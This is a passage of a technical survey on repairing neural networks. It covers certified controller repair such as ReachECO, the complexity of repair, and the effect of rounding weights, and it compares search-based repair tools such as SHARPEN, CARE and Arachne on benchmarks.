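In Car2D, the original controller steered a simulated car past two obstacles in 1,000 test runs without a failure, but the forward pass found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells and certified the result. The test runs almost never entered some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the repair removed a rare danger that testing had missed, or whether the boxes were too coarse and ReachECO changed correct actions so that the proof would succeed.

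### Ordinary networks and single failures

The main restriction of ReachECO is that it needs finitely many cells with one action each. An ordinary ReLU controller computes a different output for almost every state, so the method doesn't apply to it directly. Developers have to plan for ReachECO when training the controller, for example by using a DWC. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), which introduced BBReach, trains neural networks on a state space already divided into cells, and these networks also have one action per cell. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Docking2D has four inputs with 161 thresholds each, which already gives about 689 million cells. All three benchmarks have at most four state variables, and each needed its own formulas for the boxes and tubes.

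Several methods repair ordinary controllers over many steps, with weaker guarantees. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts from a system in which a safety controller takes over whenever it predicts danger. The method uses data from these interventions to retrain the main controller so that it needs fewer of them.

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, use a verifier only before and after the repair. Their tool, ISAR, changes the weights at random and keeps a change only if simulated runs from protected initial states still succeed. They tested it on an underwater vehicle that must stay within a certain distance of a pipe, dividing the initial states into 2,000 regions. Before the repair, the verifier proved 141 regions safe, and sampling found failures in 896. They counted a region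 as repaired if runs from 100 sampled starting points in it succeeded. By this measure, ISAR repaired 730 of the 896 failing regions (81.4%) without losing any of the 141, but the number of regions proved safe rose only to 173. On a second task, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, ISAR repaired 23.5% of the failing regions.

In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) worked on the same hill-climbing task but analysed one failure at a time. Their controller, a small neural network, failed to get the car to the top within 110 steps from one starting state. They approximated the controller by a table of 252 input cells, each with one of 20 possible actions, and checked that the table failed in the same way. They then filled in tables at random until one succeeded in simulation, and moved its entries back towards the original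 actions wherever the car still reached the top. They call the entries that remained different an actual cause of the failure, meaning a minimal set of behaviours whose change would have prevented it.

Because the simulation is deterministic, the repaired table is certain to succeed from that starting state if the simulator is exact. The guarantee does not cover other starting states, and Lu and colleagues warn that the repair may cause failures from them. If the random search finds no working table, the result is only statistical. After 3,838 failed tables, they conclude with 95% confidence that at most one table in a thousand would work, which could still be a very large number of tables.

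In the main example, 153 of the 252 cells received new actions. A run of at most 110 steps can pass through at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of these changes had no effect on the run. The set of changes therefore can't be minimal, contrary to the theorem. This is probably because the method reconsiders each entry only once, although later changes can move the car's path away from cells whose changes it had kept. ReachECO removes these unneeded changes by keeping only those in cells that the repaired controller can still reach from its initial states.

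## How hard repair is in theory, and how the tools compare in tests

Every repair method described so far that comes with a proof restricts the problem. Decoupled networks freeze the borders between linear regions, APRNN fixes the state of each ReLU in advance, and ReachECO needs a controller with finitely many cells. Complexity theory helps explain these restrictions, because nobody knows a fast algorithm for the general problem.

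### One layer and a list of points

Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that repairing even one layer of a standard network is NP-hard, although repairing a linear last layer only requires solving a linear program (LP). A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it could be used to quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm.

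A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns a well-known NP-hard puzzle into a repair problem. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable:

v = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

y₁ = ReLU(v − 1.5) + ReLU(1.5 − v), y₂ = v

Only the weights w may change. For each variable, the specification requires y₁ = 0.5 on the input where that variable's coordinate is 1 and all others are 0. On this input, v = ReLU(wᵢ) and y₁ = |v − 1.5|, so the weight wᵢ must be either 1, meaning "false", or 2, meaning "true".

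Each clause adds one more input. For "a or b or c", the three coordinates are 1 and the condition is y₂ ≥ 4. This rules out only the case where all three variables are false, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. For "a or b or not c", the coordinates are 1, 1 and −1 and the condition is y₂ ≥ 1. A repair exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The two ReLUs after the repaired layer create the choice between 1 and 2. If the on/off state of every ReLU were known for every listed input, the remaining problem would be a linear program. With n later ReLUs and m inputs, there can be 2ᵐⁿ combinations of states. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) writes single-layer repair as a mixed-integer quadratic program and leaves the choice of states to the solver.

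A decoupled network fixes in advance which ReLUs are on. Suppose all the weights in the example are 3 before the repair. On each single-variable input, only the ReLU with v − 1.5 is on, so the condition becomes wᵢ − 1.5 = 0.5 and the only solution is wᵢ = 2. The LP then tests only the assignment with every variable true, and it runs fast because it doesn't check the others.

Training is hard for a similar reason. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) places data points so that a network fitting them must have one of three slopes for each clause, and the slope determines which part of the clause is true. The data points have only two input coordinates, so training is hard even when the input has few dimensions.

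### A whole region and at most k changes

Wurm analyses a different version of the problem, in which the specification covers a whole polytope A and the repair may change at most k parameters. The question has the form

there is a change to at most k parameters such that, for all x in A, N(x) is in B.

Verification only involves checking that a property holds for all inputs. It is in co-NP, which means that a computer can quickly confirm a "no" answer when given a counterexample. Repair is like a two-move game in which the repairer chooses new parameters and an opponent then looks for an input that breaks the property. Even a correct repair is hard to check, because checking it is a verification problem.

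Problems with this two-move pattern are in the class Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p") if each move has a short description and a computer can quickly decide who has won. Wurm proves that repair is in Σ₂ᵖ if the new parameters must come from a finite grid, such as the values a number format can represent. The algorithm in the proof guesses which k parameters to change and their new values, which leaves an ordinary verification problem with fixed weights.

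If the parameters can be any real numbers, Wurm places repair in ∃∀ℝ. Problems in this class can be written as "there are real numbers such that, for all real numbers, certain polynomial equations and inequalities hold". Polynomials are needed because unknown weights multiply unknown inputs and, in deeper layers, each other.

Both results are upper bounds. Wurm conjectures that repair is complete for both classes, meaning as hard as any problem in them, but lists this as an open question. Repair is at least as hard as verification in the worst case, because when k = 0 the repairer can't change anything and the problem becomes verification, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

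If the conjecture holds and repair on a grid is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, no method that alternates between fast repair steps and a polynomial number of verifier calls can decide every case, unless several complexity classes that most theorists consider different are equal. Wurm proves a result of this kind for detecting certain backdoor triggers, but not for repair.

These results rule out a repair method that is fast, general and always right, so every tool lacks at least one of these properties. They don't predict how long a particular repair will take. Verification is also hard in the worst case, yet current verifiers answer many ACAS Xu queries within seconds.

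### Rounding changes the problem

Wurm argues that rounding the weights after a continuous search changes the problem from one over real numbers to one over a grid, and that tool developers should state which problem their tool solves.

The small network from the start of the report shows the difference. Its output is 0.5a at x = 0.5 and 1.5a + 0.5b at x = 1.5, and both values must lie between −0.8 and −0.4. The smallest ℓ1 repair changes a from −1 to about −0.867 and leaves b at 1. Suppose the hardware can store only multiples of 0.25:

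| Weights | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1.5 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −0.867, b = 1 (before rounding) | −0.433 | −0.8 | yes |
| a = −0.75, b = 1 (after rounding) | −0.375 | −0.625 | no |
| a = −1, b = 1.5 (found on the grid) | −0.5 | −0.75 | yes |

Rounding to the nearest permitted value breaks the repair, although another point on the grid gives a correct repair. Checking the rounded network would reveal the failure but would not find that other repair. Number formats used in practice are much finer than this grid, but they also have a limited range, which caused the 16-bit failures in the repaired clinical networks.

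### Searching instead of solving

Search-based tools provide no proof. They generate many candidate weights, score each on sample inputs and create new candidates from the best ones. They don't need linear regions, but a repair may exist even if the search fails to find one.

Arachne looks for weights that affect the network's output more on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. It then searches for new values for those weights using differential evolution, which creates candidates from the differences between existing ones.

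CARE estimates each neuron's causal effect on the faulty behaviour. It then adjusts the neurons with the largest effects by particle swarm optimisation, in which candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. CARE was designed to remove backdoors and reduce unfair decisions, but it can also repair ordinary misclassifications.

NeuRecover uses saved versions of the network from earlier in training. It looks for images that the network once classified correctly but now gets wrong, identifies the weights responsible, and searches for better values using particle swarm optimization.

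*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) introduced the tool SHARPEN. It ranks layers and neurons by approximate Shapley values, a game-theory measure of how much each member of a team contributes to a joint result. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that learns which weights should change together, then adjusts the highest-ranked neurons.

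Sun and colleagues compared SHARPEN with CARE and the constraint-based tool APRNN. Their score is the percentage fall in the fault's success rate minus the percentage fall in accuracy, so it can exceed 100 if accuracy rises. The table gives averages over three kinds of backdoor, and over two networks for adversarial images:

| Task | SHARPEN | CARE | APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, VGG13 | 97.8 | 92.2 | 93.2 |
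| Backdoors, ResNet18 | 104.6 | 90.1 | 77.8 |
| Backdoors, VGG16 | 86.6 | −1.4 | 83.1 |
| Adversarial images | 96.9 | 91.1 | 65.4 |

SHARPEN took an average of 80 seconds per backdoor repair, compared with 650 for APRNN and 13,655 for CARE. On five tests of unfair decisions, SHARPEN averaged 76.2, while PRDNN, the tool for decoupled networks, scored at most 41.7.

Tools with similar overall scores can differ in important ways. For one backdoor on VGG16, SHARPEN scored 88.5 and APRNN 88.1, but SHARPEN lowered accuracy by 11.3% and APRNN by only 0.1%. A user who needs the network's ordinary accuracy would prefer APRNN in that case. The scores also measure success rates on test data, so they don't account for APRNN's proofs.

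The choice of neurons matters. When Sun and colleagues let CMA-ES change randomly chosen neurons in VGG13, the backdoor's success rate fell by 0.5%, compared with 99.1% when it changed the neurons SHARPEN had selected. However, SHARPEN selected them by comparing the attacked network with a copy from before the attack, and an owner who still had such a copy could use it instead of repairing the attacked network.

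### Sixteen tools in one test

All these results come from SHARPEN's own developers. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, by You, Mo and colleagues (2025), is the largest comparison by outsiders. They collected 36 methods, then excluded one as too old and 19 that they could not reproduce or adapt. The remaining 16 include Arachne, CARE and NeuRecover, but not NNrepair, PRDNN, APRNN or SpecRepair. The only layer-level repair methods among them are REASSURE and 3M-DNN, the tool for changing several layers.

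You and colleagues tested the tools on five image classifiers, from an 8-layer network for MNIST to DenseNet121, a 249-layer network for ImageNet's thousand classes. They used separate images for training, repair, choosing the best repaired network and final testing, and ran each tool three times. Some tool developers had used test images during repair or to choose their settings, which makes results look better than they are.

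The study groups the tools by what they change. Model-level tools retrain or adjust the whole network, usually with new or specially selected data. The averages were:

| Group | Tools | Relative change in accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model level | 6 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer level | 2 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron level | 8 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

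The last two columns are percentages of different totals. "Errors corrected" is a share of the images that the original network got wrong. (The paper's formula divides by all test images, but its results fit only this reading.) "Correct answers broken" is a share of all test images, so on a network with 86% accuracy, breaking 1% of all answers cancels out correcting about 7% of the errors.

This is easier to see in numbers of images. The CIFAR-10 network, a VGG16, misclassified about 689 of 5,000 test images. The counts below follow from the study's percentages:

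| Tool | Method | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Accuracy (86.22% before) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | moves all weights towards those of better networks | 254 | 269 | 85.93% | 227 h |
| HUDD | retrains on images that resemble typical failures | 251 | 239 | 86.47% | 6 h 46 min |
| I-REPAIR | gradient descent on the most suspicious weights | 135 | 368 | 81.6% | 36 min |
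| NeuRecover | search | 47 | 69 | 85.80% | 6 h 27 min |
| Arachne | search | 37 | 38 | 86.21% | 19 min |
| CARE | search | 8 | 18 | 86.03% | 20 min |
| VERE | changes neurons within bounds from a verifier | 4 | 3 | 86.23% | 4 min |
| FSGMix | fine-tunes on altered training images | 2 | 1 | 86.25% | 13 min |
| 3M-DNN | searches with a verifier | 0 | 0 | 86.22% | 49 s |

Most of these tools barely changed overall accuracy because the answers they broke largely offset the ones they corrected. HUDD changed the outcome for about 490 images, for a net gain of 12 correct answers. Arachne broke as many answers as it corrected, and NeuRecover broke more than it corrected, even though its developers designed it to avoid regressions.

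To save computing time, You et al. let 3M-DNN repair only one part of each network, and they measured its effect on images outside the repair set. The zeros therefore show that the repair did not generalise and did no damage on this network, but 3M-DNN may have corrected the images in the repair set exactly as intended. On a network for classifying faces, it broke 3.24% of the answers and increased the measured gap between racial groups by 44%.

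You et al. found that a tool corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases across all networks. Ten of those cases involved model-level tools. No tool was in the top group on every measure. The measures also included resistance to adversarial attacks and equal treatment of different groups. HUDD, for instance, made every network easier to attack.

### Large networks and fine-tuning

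Results generally worsened as networks grew. Apricot corrected over 70% of errors on MNIST but only 2.6% on a harder version of CIFAR-10, and it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by more than 10%. Arachne took almost eight hours to correct 0.34% of errors on ImageNet.

The layer-level tools could not repair the ImageNet network. 3M-DNN ran out of memory, and REASSURE requires at least three fully connected layers in a row, which limited it to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Where the layer-level tools worked, they were the fastest, taking between 13 seconds and about four minutes. VERE ran only on CIFAR-10, so the study's claim that it preserves accuracy "across all datasets" is based on one network.

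Fine-tuning did better at this scale. FSGMix and DeepRepair, which fine-tunes on images altered to look like the failures, corrected more ImageNet errors than the search-based tools without reducing accuracy. You et al. recommend both for large networks. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment on foggy digits, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings and enough examples also generalised better than a proved repair.

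This kind of comparison can't show whether proved repair is worthwhile. Its closest measure of a region property is the success rate of adversarial attacks, which is a test and not a proof. You and colleagues recommend 3M-DNN, REASSURE and VERE for tasks that require strict verification, but they did not check whether any repaired network satisfied a formal property. Accuracy is the right measure for a user who wants a better photo classifier, but for a rule such as φ8, the main question is whether a verifier can prove that the repaired network satisfies it.

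You and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by combining the original network's answers with those of the repaired one, for example by averaging the two networks' confidence in each label. In the case they report in detail, this reduced the number of broken answers while keeping accuracy relatively high, but it requires running both networks on each image.

### No regressions allowed

In a Fujitsu report, Nakagawa and colleagues examine repair for a user who accepts no broken answers. Some of them helped develop NeuRecover, so the evaluation isn't independent, but they are frank about the tool's limits. They used a simplified version, NeuRecoverLite, because nobody had saved the network's training history. The 28-layer network sorted pictures of cars into seven classes, and the whole dataset contained 10,186 images.

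NeuRecoverLite scores each candidate mainly by

(share of failing images repaired) + α · (share of passing images still correct)

with further terms for the network's loss. A larger α makes regressions more costly. Raising it from 4 to 6 reduced the number of regressions, but also the number of repairs. A stricter option gives any candidate that breaks even one of the sampled passing images a score of zero.

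When Nakagawa and colleagues doubled the number of passing images from 500 to 1,000, the repaired network unexpectedly had more regressions. They attribute this to the scoring formula. With α = 6, breaking one image out of 500 lowers the score by 0.012, but breaking one out of 1,000 lowers it by only 0.006, while the reward for each repair stays the same. Doubling α as well would have kept the penalty at 0.012.

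In one test, the researchers simulated a change in the data by making front and rear views rare during training and common during repair. They again found a setting without regressions, but it repaired even fewer images than without this change. In general, when they allowed no regressions on either training or test images, the tool repaired very few images, sometimes one or none. Some settings avoided regressions by leaving the weights almost unchanged.

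The score also gives every repaired image equal weight, so the search favours errors that are easy to correct or that resemble many others. A rare but serious failure may remain even when the total number of repairs is high. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore want repair tools to account for the importance and difficulty of each case. A constraint-based tool can already make a particular correction a condition that every solution must satisfy.
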